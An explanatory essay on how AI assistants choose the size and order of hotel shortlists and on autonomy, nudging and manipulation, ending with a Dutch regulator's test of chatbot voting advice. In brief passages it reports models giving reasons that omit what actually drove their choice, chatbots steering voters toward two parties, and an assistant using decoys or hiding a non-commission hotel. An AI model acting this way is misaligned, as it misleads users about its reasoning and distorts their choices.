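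Travellers can adjust a recommendation much as the physicians did, by asking for something like the Adler but quieter. But the physicians had the training and the patient's details to see what was wrong with the advice. A traveller who has never been to the city can correct the recommendation only on points the assistant's description mentions.

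## How can the best number and order be worked out?

A simple calculation can weigh the benefit of adding a hotel to a shortlist against the effort of reading about it. Suppose each hotel is worth between 0 and 100 points to the traveller, with every value equally likely and each hotel's value independent of the others. The assistant knows nothing about the traveller's taste, so it picks from the forty hotels at random. The traveller reads about every hotel on the list and books the best.

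### The best of several hotels

On average, a single hotel is worth 50 points and the best of *k* hotels is worth 100*k*/(*k* + 1). This is because *k* random values divide the range into *k* + 1 gaps of the same average size, and only one gap lies above the best hotel. With four hotels, the five gaps average 20 points each, so the best hotel is worth 80 points on average.

Now suppose the time it takes to read about each hotel is worth 4 points to the traveller. If the best possible hotel is worth €50 more to them than the worst, 4 points are worth €2, or six minutes at €20 an hour. The table also shows the result for someone in a hurry, for whom that time is worth 8 points.

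| Hotels on the list | Average value of the best | After a reading cost of 4 each | After a reading cost of 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 63.0 | **51.0** |
| 4 | 80.0 | **64.0** | 48.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| 40 | 97.6 | −62.4 | −222.4 |

The best number is four at the lower cost and three at the higher one. In both columns the result rises and then falls, like the inverted U that some experiments on choice overload found. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so an assistant doesn't need to find the exact number. At the lower cost, a list of three or five is at most one point worse than a list of four.

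The assistant's knowledge of the traveller matters more. Suppose it knows enough to find hotels worth between 80 and 100 points. One hotel is worth 90 points on average, and the better of two is worth 93.3. The second hotel adds 3.3 points, but reading about it takes away 4, so the best list has one hotel.

In general, if the range of uncertainty is *R* points, adding one more hotel to a list of *k* raises the average value of the best one by *R*/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). As the assistant learns more about the traveller, *R* shrinks, so the right number of hotels falls. An assistant that always showed five would show too many to a regular customer whose taste it knows well, and possibly too few to a stranger who typed eight words.

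### Asking a question instead of adding hotels

The assistant can also reduce its uncertainty by asking a question. Suppose answering a question about noise takes the traveller 4 points of effort, and the answer lets the assistant pick only hotels worth between 50 and 100. The best list then has three hotels and leaves the traveller with 75.5 points after the effort of reading it, or 71.5 after the effort of answering the question as well. Without the question, the best possible result was 64, so the question would be worth asking even if answering it took 11 points of effort.

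*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) studies this trade-off in a mathematical model where products have many features. The user can put effort into describing their taste, comparing recommendations, or both. In the model, the best list gets longer as describing becomes harder and shorter as comparing becomes harder, in which case the user should also describe more.

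The best mix also depends on how the assistant picks its recommendations. It may draw each one at random from its beliefs about what the user might want, which Dong and colleagues consider the natural behaviour of a generative model. In that case, some description and several recommendations often work best together. If its developers can tune it to stay closer to what the user said, the user does better overall, and the best approach is to rely almost entirely on either description or comparison, whichever takes less effort.

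In their model, unlike in the table above, the effort of comparing options grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from two hotels to four adds as much effort as going from 20 to 40. If each doubling of the list added 4 points of effort for our traveller, the best list would have 15 hotels instead of four.

The effort an extra option takes depends on how the user reads. A traveller who reads a paragraph about each hotel spends roughly the same effort on every one, while a traveller who skims a table and rejects most rows at a glance spends little on an extra row. A table can therefore be longer than a list of paragraphs.

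### The value of a whole list

A second hotel adds little to a shortlist if it appeals to the same people as the first. The analysis so far ignores this because it treats the hotels as interchangeable and considers only their number. The *expected utility of a set* accounts for this overlap. It is the average value people get from a shortlist when each picks the option that suits them best.

To calculate it, take each type of traveller, find the value to them of their favourite hotel on the list, and average these values according to how common each type is. For a list *S*, this is

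*EU*(*S*) = Σ *p*ₜ × max *u*ₜ(*h*)

where *p*ₜ is the share of travellers of type *t*, *u*ₜ(*h*) is the value of hotel *h* to them, and the maximum is over the hotels in *S*.

Suppose 60% of the travellers who ask for "a quiet hotel near the centre" care mainly about quiet, and the other 40% care mainly about being central. The assistant can't tell which type it is talking to, and has three hotels to choose from.

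| Hotel | Value to those who want quiet | Value to those who want the centre | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Linde | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Zentral | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |

If the assistant lists the two hotels with the highest averages, the Adler and the Linde, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8. That is no better than listing the Adler alone, because nobody prefers the Linde. If it lists the Adler and the Zentral, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9, or 9.6. The Zentral has the lowest average of the three, but it is the only hotel that suits the second type of traveller.

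The best single option may not belong on the best list. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give an example with four laptops. Half the buyers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. One laptop is very fast with a poor battery, one is slow with an excellent battery, and two are moderate in both. The moderate laptops have the highest average value, 0.55 out of 1, and a list of both is worth 0.60. The other two average 0.525 each, but a list of both is worth 1.

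A list is usefully varied when its options suit different people. Five hotels with different architecture and breakfast menus don't help a traveller who needs quiet if all five are noisy. A designer who wants variety therefore has to start from the ways travellers differ.

Viappiani and Boutilier also tested lists on simulated users, with a database of 187 student rentals. They measured the most a user could lose by choosing from the list instead of the whole database. At every list length they tested, methods that considered the list as a whole did better than picking the individually safest options.

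### Building a list one option at a time

Finding the best five of forty hotels by checking every possible list means calculating 658,008 expected utilities. A *greedy* method starts with the best single hotel, then repeatedly adds whichever hotel raises the list's expected utility the most. For a list of five, this takes only 190 calculations (40 + 39 + 38 + 37 + 36).

This works because the expected utility of a set has diminishing returns. An extra hotel helps only the travellers who prefer it to everything already on the list. As the list grows, there are fewer such travellers, and each of them gains less. For the same reason, the assistant can stop once the best remaining hotel adds too little to justify the effort of reading about it, since none of the others will be worth adding later.

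Viappiani and Boutilier use a classic result about diminishing returns to show how far the greedy method can fall short. If people always pick their favourite, a greedy list of two is worth at least 75% as much as the best possible list of two. The guarantee is about 67% for five options and never falls below 63%, however long the list.

In the laptop example, the greedy method falls short because it never reconsiders its first pick, which made sense only for a list of one. It starts with a moderate laptop because that has the highest average, and then adds an extreme one. This list is worth 0.80, while the two extremes together are worth 1.

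All of these calculations need estimates of what different travellers want and how common each type is. If 90% of travellers wanted quiet, adding the Zentral to the Adler would raise the expected utility by only 0.7 points instead of 2.8, and the Zentral might no longer be worth the reading time.

### Why the best list is also the best question

The assistant also learns something about the traveller's taste from which hotel they pick from a shortlist. It might therefore seem to have to choose between showing the hotels most likely to please the traveller and showing the ones that would reveal most about what they want.

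Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that this dilemma often doesn't exist. If people always pick the option they like best, the best list of a given length to recommend is also the best list of that length to use as a question. The best question is the list that lets the assistant make the best single recommendation after the traveller picks a favourite and the assistant updates its beliefs.

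The proof uses a way to turn any good question into an equally good list. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller to choose between the Linde and the Zentral. As a list, this pair is worth 9.0, because travellers who want quiet get the Linde. As a question, it is worth 9.6, because the assistant can then recommend the Adler to travellers who choose the Linde, and they like the Adler even more.

We can replace each hotel in the question with the one the assistant would recommend to someone who picked it. The Linde becomes the Adler, and the Zentral stays. The new pair is worth 9.6 as a list, as much as the old pair was worth as a question. The same replacement works for any question, so no question can be worth more than the best list. The best list loses no value when used as a question, since the assistant can always recommend whatever the traveller picked, so it is also one of the best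 questions.

An assistant can also use the replacement step to improve any list of hotels, repeating it until the list stops changing. If people choose without error, no step makes the list worse, though the process can end on a list that isn't the best.

De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, applied the same measure to people an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan. Their method shows a person two to four plans for changing the decision, such as earning more or getting a degree, and learns from the choice which changes are hardest for that person. In tests, after only a few questions, it found plans that were up to 50% easier for the person than those from methods that ignored individual preferences.

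The theorem covers only one question followed by one recommendation, not how a chat assistant should plan a long conversation. It also compares only questions of the form "which of these do you prefer?", so it doesn't establish whether asking "does noise bother you?" would be better.

Early in a conversation, people seem to prefer questions about features to questions about particular items. Participants in a user study reported in *When and How to Ask* (2026) mostly made that choice when they read dialogues and picked how the system should reply.

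In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) suggest an approach in between, asking people to compare items described by only a few features. An assistant could ask "quiet and 20 minutes' walk away, or lively and in the centre?" without naming a hotel. This suits spoken conversations, where comparing full descriptions is hard.

### When people pick the wrong option

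An extra option can lower the expected utility of a list if people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose travellers pick each hotel that isn't their favourite 5% of the time, perhaps because they misread a description. A list of the Adler and the Zentral is then worth 9.19 instead of 9.6. Adding the Linde lowers the list's value to 9.02, because the Linde is nobody's favourite and gives travellers another hotel to pick by mistake.

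The best list is still the best question under this kind of error, as long as the assistant is allowed to use a shorter list when that works better. In another common model, people are more likely to confuse options of similar value. Under that model, the best list is only close to the best question, and Viappiani and Boutilier calculate how large the gap can be.

The second model also shows which mistakes matter most. In one example, on a scale from 0 to 1, people choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 are wrong almost half the time, but lose only 0.005 on average. People choosing between options worth 1 and 0 lose 0.047, because they are rarely wrong. The loss is largest, at 0.089, for options worth 0.66 and 0.33, where people are wrong 27% of the time and the difference is big enough to matter. To prevent the mistakes that lose the most value, an assistant should therefore take most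 care to explain moderate differences.

### Working out the order

The expected utility of a set doesn't depend on order, because it is calculated as if people consider every option. Order matters when some people stop early. Suppose half of all travellers read about only the first hotel and the rest read about both. Travellers then get 8.2 points on average if the Adler is first and 6.9 if the Zentral is first.

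Each place on the list should go to the hotel that adds most to the ones above it, which is the order in which the greedy method picks them. This can differ from ranking by average score, which puts the Adler first, the Linde second and the Zentral third. With that ranking, a traveller who stops after two hotels gets an average of 6.8. If the Zentral comes second, that traveller gets 9.6.

That order is not always best if most people read further. In the laptop example, it puts a moderate laptop first, which helps only the buyers who stop there. A list of the two extreme laptops is better unless more than about 89% of buyers look only at the first option. To choose between these orders, a designer needs to know how far people read, which the assistant's own logs may not show.

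When two hotels are nearly tied, the assistant can shuffle them. Suppose one is worth 80 points to the traveller and the other 79.5, and 60% of travellers book whichever comes first and the rest book the other. Travellers get 79.8 points on average if the better hotel always comes first and 79.75 if the order is shuffled, a negligible difference. But shuffling raises the second hotel's share of bookings from 40% to 50%, which is a quarter more bookings. The assistant's estimates are unlikely to be accurate to half a point anyway. If the hotels were worth 80 and 60, shuffling would lower the travellers' average by two points, which is harder to justify.

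Shuffling near-ties also lets the assistant's developers measure how much position affects bookings, as Expedia's random lists did, without showing anyone a noticeably worse list.

If the assistant doesn't know which type of traveller it is talking to, it can group the hotels by need, since no single order suits everyone. For example, it might list three hotels under "quieter, but a longer walk" and three under "central, but livelier". A traveller who wants quiet can then read the two headings and three hotels instead of all six. If reading a heading takes 1 point of effort and reading about a hotel takes 4, the total is 14 points instead of 24. The group that suits more people should come first, and the hotels within each group can run from best to worst.

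Headings save less effort for travellers who don't yet know what they want, since they may have to read both groups. But the headings show them that they are choosing between quiet and a short walk, which they might not notice in a plain list of six.

### When one option changes how another looks

All these calculations assume that a traveller judges each hotel independently of the others on the list. If so, adding the Linde to a list of the Adler and the Zentral should make no difference to someone who chooses without error. But in experiments, adding an option like this sometimes changes what people choose.

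The *attraction effect* occurs when adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that one more popular. The Linde is never better than the Adler, so it could act as such a decoy. A traveller torn between quiet and the centre can't easily say whether the Adler is better than the Zentral, but can see at once that the Adler is better than the Linde, and may book the Adler for that reason. If this led a quarter of the travellers who want the centre to book the Adler instead, the expected utility of the list would fall from 9.6 to 8.9.

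The *compromise effect* occurs when an option becomes more popular because a new option has put it in the middle. A €120 hotel is the expensive choice next to a €90 hotel, but it looks like a sensible compromise when the list also includes a €150 hotel.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites a well-known case in which sales of the retailer Williams-Sonoma's original bread maker rose after it introduced a larger, more expensive model, although the original's price and quality had not changed.

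The attraction effect may be less common outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared when experiments described every feature of a product with a number, but not when people tried the products. It also disappeared when a picture replaced even one of the numbers, as when people compared hotel rooms by price and a photo. Other research later found the effect in crowdfunding, so it isn't limited to artificial examples.

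The risk is probably greatest when an assistant presents a table of prices, distances and review scores, because such a table closely resembles the materials that produce the effect. Photos might reduce the risk. The simplest precaution is to leave out dominated hotels like the Linde, which add nothing useful and may mislead a reader in a hurry.

### An accurate shortlist that leaves some buyers worse off

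A good second option can also distort a choice, so removing decoys doesn't solve the whole problem. Guo and colleagues show this in a model of a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform sells two of them, and without AI, buyers compare only those two. An AI assistant can also recommend the third. It knows exactly how much each buyer values quality, and it shows each buyer the two products that are best for them.

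The buyers, however, pay too much attention to whatever stands out. They give too little weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally less between the two products. Guo and colleagues take this idea from *salience theory*, which explains attraction and compromise effects in a similar way.

This example uses invented prices but follows the model's rules for how people choose. A traveller truly values a night in the top hotel at €200, in the mid-range one at €140 and in the basic one at €80. Price stands out in every comparison here, so the traveller acts as if quality were worth half as much.

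| Hotel | True value | Value as it seems | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | €200 | €100 | €90 | €85 |
| Middling | €140 | €70 | not shown | €50 |
| Basic | €80 | €40 | €32 | €28 |

Without the assistant, the traveller compares the top hotel with the basic one. The top hotel seems to be worth €10 more than it costs and the basic one €8 more, so the traveller books the top hotel. It is actually worth €110 more than it costs.

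With the assistant, competition has lowered the prices. The assistant correctly shows this traveller the two best hotels for them, which are the top one, with a true gain of €115, and the middling one, with a gain of €90. But to the traveller, the top hotel now seems to be worth only €15 more than it costs, and the middling one €20 more. The traveller books the middling hotel and gains €90, which is €20 less than before, even though the best hotel was on the list and had become cheaper.

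Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", and it affects only some buyers. When the platform sells the high- and low-quality products, as in this example, buyers as a group always gain from the assistant in the cases the model can solve, because prices fall and buyers have more to choose from. When the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can also lead both sellers to raise their prices, and buyers as a group can lose.

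Delegation avoids the distorted comparison. An assistant that picked the top hotel and asked for approval would give this traveller the full €115. But when delegation makes buyers' choices reflect the full value of quality, a high-quality seller can sometimes charge more, so some buyers may still lose.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) found a related problem in a simulated market where two sellers could make their prices hard to compare. AI buyers chose more accurately with a calculator than with clearer price disclosure. But after the sellers adapted, the lowest estimate of consumers' net gain was 32.9 with the calculator and 53.1 with disclosure. The study concerns AI buyers rather than shortlists, but it also shows that accurate choices at fixed prices don't guarantee a better result for consumers.

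The model by Guo and colleagues is theoretical and doesn't measure how often shortlists cause harm. It covers three products and lists of two, and it assumes that the assistant knows each buyer's taste perfectly. The paradox also depends on how strongly price distracts buyers, which would vary from person to person. An assistant might reduce the distraction by describing what the higher price buys, such as an extra hour of sleep, as prominently as the price.

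An assistant could also choose the list by predicting what the traveller will book. In the example, it would show the top hotel beside the basic one. At the new prices, the top hotel seems worth €15 more than it costs and the basic one €12 more, so the traveller would book the top hotel and gain €115. This list is less accurate than the first, because it leaves out the second-best hotel, but it leads to a better choice. However, the assistant would be including the basic hotel for its effect on how the top one looks, as a seller does with a decoy. And if it has misjudged the traveller, it will have hidden the hotel they would have been happiest with.

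## When does a shortlist respect a person's autonomy?

*Autonomy* roughly means running one's own life. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, so they can judge the same shortlist differently. Suppose the assistant shows the traveller three of the forty hotels that fit the request. On one account, the traveller's autonomy depends on which options they have. On another, it depends on whose standards decide the choice, and on a third, it depends on who controls the list and what stops them from misusing it.

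### Having enough options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates an inadequate range with a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there. He has food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no important choices.

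On this account, the variety of options matters more than their number. Raz says that hundreds of identical houses in identical surroundings offer hardly any choice compared with a town flat and a suburban house. By the same reasoning, a quiet hotel, a central one and a cheap one with shared bathrooms give the traveller more choice than ten similar hotels beside the ring road.

Raz's account concerns a person's whole life, though, and one booking is a small part of it. The traveller can also still find the other thirty-seven hotels with an ordinary search. The account therefore gives little reason to object to most hotel shortlists. Its requirements are stricter if someone relies on the same assistant to find jobs, homes and doctors, because the assistant then filters most of the important options in that person's life.

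### Choosing by standards you endorse

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. One drug addict may be content to want the drug, while another wants it but wishes the craving did not lead them to take it. The second addict takes the drug against their own will, even though nobody forces them.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper preferences and values. This reflection must be the person's own, so deception or manipulation can undermine it.

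Suppose the traveller has a job interview on the second morning. A photo of a rooftop bar tempts them, but on reflection they would rather sleep. A shortlist that opens with photos of bars appeals to a desire they would prefer to ignore, while one that opens with soundproofing helps them act on the desire they endorse, which is to sleep. On this account, three hotels are enough if the traveller would accept the standards the assistant used to remove the rest.

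Assistants can also influence people's standards. After years with a hotel assistant that never asks about noise, someone may sincerely endorse caring mostly about price. Dworkin's independence requirement is meant to exclude standards acquired in the wrong way, but to apply it we need to know which influences count as wrong. This question is the subject of the debates over nudging and manipulation.

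### Freedom from unchecked power

A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only because the master allows it. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the slave is still unfree. In his view, one person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they use it. He counts setting the agenda as interference, and that would include deciding which hotels a traveller hears about.

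On this account, a shortlist of three excellent hotels could still be a problem if the company behind the assistant can replace them with three worse ones without anyone noticing or being able to stop it. Possible checks include a way to see the other hotels, rival assistants for comparison, and audits of the answers by outside researchers.

One could object that every good adviser has this kind of power. A friend who grew up in the city could also send the traveller to a bad hotel, and nobody thinks the friend dominates them. The comparison with slavery is strained, because the traveller can stop using the assistant. But leaving is a weak check if people can't tell when they have a reason to leave, and a traveller who sees three hotels can't know that a better one is missing. The friend also advises only a few people, while a company can change the advice that millions receive at once.

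### Dworkin on whether more choice is better

Every shortlist would reduce a person's autonomy if autonomy were only a matter of having as many options as possible. In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), Dworkin argues that an extra option can leave a person worse off even if they choose perfectly.

Deciding takes time and can be unpleasant. A new option also makes people responsible for not taking it. Before prenatal tests existed, nobody could blame parents for having a child with a condition the tests now detect. Once the tests are available, parents may face blame whatever they decide, or pressure to make the choice others expect.

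The same can happen with hotels. Suppose the traveller's employer pays for any reasonable hotel under €150 a night, and the assistant adds a €60 hostel to the list. In standard economic theory, the traveller can simply ignore the hostel. But if a manager sees the list, the traveller may have to explain why they spent €80 more a night, which nobody would have asked if the hostel had not been listed, and ignoring the hostel can't undo that.

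Choices often help us get what we want, but Dworkin thinks that being recognised as someone capable of making them is what is valuable in itself. An assistant could therefore respect a traveller with a list of three hotels and fail to respect them with a list of forty, for instance if it made the noise ratings hard to find.

The argument shows that a person may reasonably want fewer options, but it doesn't show that someone else may remove them without asking.

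### The dispute over nudging

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example in *Nudge* (2008) is a school cafeteria, where children eat more of whatever is at eye level. The manager has to put something there, and they think the manager should choose the arrangement that leaves the children best off. They defend the same approach for pensions and health care under the name *libertarian paternalism*. It is paternalistic because it aims to improve people's lives by their own standards, and libertarian because people can still easily choose any option.

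An assistant listing hotels may put the quiet one first to protect the traveller's sleep, as long as the traveller can pick another just as easily.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that keeping every option open protects freedom of choice but not necessarily autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. If a nudge works because people are inattentive or biased, their choice partly reflects the tactics of whoever designed the nudge. Rational persuasion is different because it gives people reasons they can assess and reject.

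They also reject the argument that deliberate influence is acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. Suppose the traveller takes the first hotel on an alphabetical list out of laziness. The order has affected the choice, but nobody has imposed their will on the traveller. A designer who puts that hotel first because travellers are lazy does impose their will.

Sunstein defends nudging in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), pointing out that many nudges help people deliberate. For example, a note that a room faces a tram line gives the traveller a fact to think about. Sunstein also argues that nudges can support autonomy overall by saving people's attention for decisions that matter more to them, such as where to work.

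Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that even defaults and prominent positions can give people reasons, because they work as implicit recommendations. If an assistant puts the best match first, a traveller who books it without much thought is responding sensibly to evidence. Levy's argument seems right for an honest ranking, but not when hotels pay for first place.

The objection from unchecked power needs a separate answer, since even a helpful nudge can come from someone accountable to nobody. Andreas Schmidt argues in *The Power to Nudge* (2017) that governments can nudge without dominating people if the nudges are transparent and under democratic control. Travellers can't vote on how a company's assistant ranks hotels, so competition and regulation have to check the company's power instead. Neither works well when people can't see what the assistant does.

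Scholars also disagree about how much transparency is enough. Thaler and Sunstein say that choice architects should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. Luc Bovens argued in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that this standard is too weak, because a government could announce once that it uses nudges and then leave people unaware of each one. Bovens suggests that an attentive person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens. By that standard, the shortlist itself has to show what decided the order, and a help page about ranking is not enough.

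The need to put a list in some order excuses the assistant for having an influence, but it doesn't excuse any particular order. A designer can still choose an order for a reason that the traveller would accept, and can state that reason in half a sentence.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential account of manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They argue that manipulating someone means influencing their decision intentionally and covertly, usually by exploiting some weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which is open, and from coercion, which the victim notices.

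The account explains why people feel used when they discover that someone has steered them. It also implies that many distorted shortlists are not manipulative. If a model favours well-known brands because of its training data, for example, nobody intended that result. The traveller may still have a complaint about the range of options or the company's power, but not about manipulation.

Steering that still works after disclosure is a harder case for this account. In the Kindle experiment, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label. If the label made the influence open, the account has to classify the model's steering as persuasion.

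Its defenders can reply that the label disclosed only part of the influence. People who read the label knew that the model was promoting a book, but not that it would describe the other four dully. That tactic stayed hidden because people can't easily notice missing praise.

Suppose an assistant tells travellers that the Adler hotel has paid for promotion, that the text praises it for this reason, and that the descriptions of the other hotels leave out their strong points. Suppose travellers still book the Adler as often as they did before this disclosure. The assistant no longer hides the bias, but it still hasn't given travellers what they need to compare the hotels.

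Other accounts handle this case better. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals good reasons to the other person, and that manipulation is often hidden but doesn't have to be. Guilt trips support Klenk, because people often recognise them and give in anyway.

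The terms "sufficiently" and "careless" in these accounts are vague, whereas a regulator can check whether a label is present. Secrecy is strong evidence that something is wrong with a shortlist. But if disclosure were all that mattered, it would be acceptable for a company to distort every description as long as it added a one-word label.

### Asking for one answer

Some travellers don't want a shortlist. If one writes "just pick one, I'm boarding" and the assistant replies with three hotels and a comparison table, it has ignored the traveller's decision to stop thinking about hotels. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that requiring people to choose when they would rather not can be paternalistic. It replaces their judgement about how to use their time with someone else's belief that choosing is good for them.

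Dworkin had earlier reached a similar view, that people who want restrictions on themselves, such as monks who accept monastic discipline, are not less autonomous for that reason alone. They may have thought harder about how to live than people who keep every option open.

Sunstein also warns that people who never choose may not learn what they like, and that whoever chooses for them may have poor information or bad motives. In uncertain cases, he suggests asking people whether they want to choose or accept a default. An assistant could do this with one short question, asking whether the user wants its single pick or three options to compare. Someone who simply asks for "a quiet hotel near the centre" hasn't said which they want, so they haven't asked the assistant to decide.

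A request to delegate is *informed* if the traveller understands what they are handing over. They don't need to know about all forty hotels, since avoiding that work is the purpose of delegating. They do need to know

- whether the assistant will name a hotel or actually book it
- which standards it will use where the request left a gap
- which hotels it can search
- whether anyone pays for the result.

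The assistant can explain all of this in two sentences. For example, it might say that it will search one booking site, prioritise quiet over price, take no commission, and book after the traveller confirms.

A request is *revocable* if the traveller can take the decision back. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for caring about this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a person can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that gives us a reason to respect their choices. A similar issue arises with hotel cancellations, though less is at stake. Suppose a room costs €140 a night with free cancellation and €130 without. An assistant told to find the best price would choose the second, which saves €30 over three nights but commits the traveller to €390. The saving may be worth it, but the assistant should ask before taking a step the traveller can't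 undo, even if they have delegated everything else.

Standing instructions need more care than single requests. A traveller who said "Always book my hotels" in March, when every trip was for work, probably didn't have their honeymoon in mind. The assistant can check again when the purpose, price or travel companions change. Cancelling the instruction should also be as easy as giving it.

### One hotel on request, or three with reasons

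If the traveller asks for one hotel, giving them one can respect their autonomy under all three accounts. The other hotels are still available, the traveller chose to get a single suggestion, and they can refuse it. People in the drone experiment felt less free when only one action was available, but they hadn't asked the AI to remove the others. The remaining worry is about power, because a single answer gives the traveller nothing to compare it with. A button that shows the next-best hotels would help, even if few people use it.

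Suppose the assistant gives three hotels, explains that it looked for rooms under €150 and ranked them by guests' comments about noise and then by walking distance, and offers to show the rest. This does well on every account of autonomy, largely because the assistant states its criteria. A traveller who isn't bothered by noise can see that the ranking uses the wrong standard for them and easily correct it.

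The criteria help only if they produced the list. In the test of twelve models that recommended hotels, position affected some models' choices but almost never appeared in the reasons they gave. A reason that a model writes afterwards may therefore sound plausible without being why it made the choice. It would be safer to filter and sort the hotels by explicit rules and then report those rules.

The offer to show more also has to be genuine. The assistant should give the same information about the other thirty-seven hotels as about the first three, so that the traveller can compare them. An assistant without a catalogue should refer the traveller to a booking site instead.

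### The cheaper hotel that pays no commission

Suppose the assistant leaves out the cheapest suitable hotel because that hotel doesn't pay commission. To judge this, we need to know what the assistant should have shown instead. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) argues that an unfiltered list is generally the wrong comparison, because selecting and ordering are part of the service that a platform provides. We therefore shouldn't judge the assistant's shortlist against a list of all forty hotels in no particular order.

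In their earlier paper, Franck and Peitz use a better comparison, independent advice. They contrast it with commercial aims, but also with welfare and the public interest. An assistant that pushed a greener hotel on someone who hadn't asked for one would therefore also depart from independent advice, although for a nobler reason.

The second paper expresses a recommendation as a score. In a simple version, each hotel's score is

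*value to the traveller* − *α* × *price*

where *α* is the weight that the platform gives to price. If *α* is 1, the platform ranks hotels by how much the traveller gains. If *α* is 0, it ignores price. Ignoring price is not necessarily a mistake. When every hotel has the same costs, it is the right rule for a platform that cares equally about travellers and hotels, because a higher price only moves money from one to the other. But an adviser that works only for the traveller would set *α* to 1.

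A platform can put anything else into the score as well, including its own commission. Suppose three of these four hotels pay 20%.

| Hotel | Value to the traveller | Price | Commission | Traveller's gain | Gain plus commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | €150 | €100 | €0 | **€50** | €50 |
| Linde | €155 | €120 | €24 | €35 | **€59** |
| Krone | €160 | €130 | €26 | €30 | €56 |
| Zentral | €170 | €145 | €29 | €25 | €54 |

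An independent adviser would rank the Adler first. When the platform adds its commission to the score, the Adler comes last and drops off the three-hotel shortlist. The traveller books the Linde instead and loses €45 over the three-night stay, while the platform earns €72. Every hotel on the list fits the request, and everything the assistant writes about them can be true.

The €45 is accurate only if prices stay the same. Franck and Peitz point out that businesses respond to how a platform ranks them. The Adler might start paying commission and raise its price to cover it, or the Linde might cut its price if the platform started ranking by travellers' gains. They show that accounting for such responses can even reverse the estimated effect on welfare, so a regulator can't work out the harm from a table like this one.

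The platform failed to respect the traveller's autonomy regardless of those estimates, because it removed a hotel by a standard the traveller couldn't see and would reject. Three varied hotels are still a reasonable range, so the number of options isn't the problem. Removing the hotel would be wrong even if the traveller preferred the Linde and lost nothing. It also fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence, since the platform acts intentionally and relies on the traveller's belief that the list shows the best matches.

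A notice that "we may earn commission" would not fix this, because it is also true of platforms that rank honestly. The platform would have to tell the traveller that the list leaves out hotels that don't pay. If it doesn't want to disclose that, it could include the Adler instead.

### Which party to vote for

Voting advice is a harder case, because a vote affects other people and the voter can't cancel it later. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok) in October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election.

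The Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the authority based its voter profiles on validated Dutch voting aids. The authority looked at which party each chatbot put first. In more than 56% of cases, that party was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Labour and the Greens. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that one chatbot put one of these two first in over 80% of cases.

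Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) notes that fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time and that polls gave these two 20% and 16% of the vote. Accurate advice would have put one of the two first about 13% of the time if the profiles had been spread evenly over the fifteen parties, and 36% of the time if they had matched the polls. The chatbots did so 56% of the time. Even in the more generous case, 64 of every 100 voters belonged with another party, and the chatbots must have sent at least 20 of them, or 31%, to one of these two.

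The chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*. International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, adds that the chatbots often named the same two parties whether or not these matched the user's stated preferences. It also reports that the authority considered the bias clear but not deliberate.

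The chatbots didn't manipulate voters in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, because nobody intended the bias. Voters also kept their full range of options, since every party was on the ballot. But the advice fails by Dworkin's standard. When a chatbot recommends a party that doesn't share the views a voter has described, it interferes with the voter's attempt to choose by their own values.

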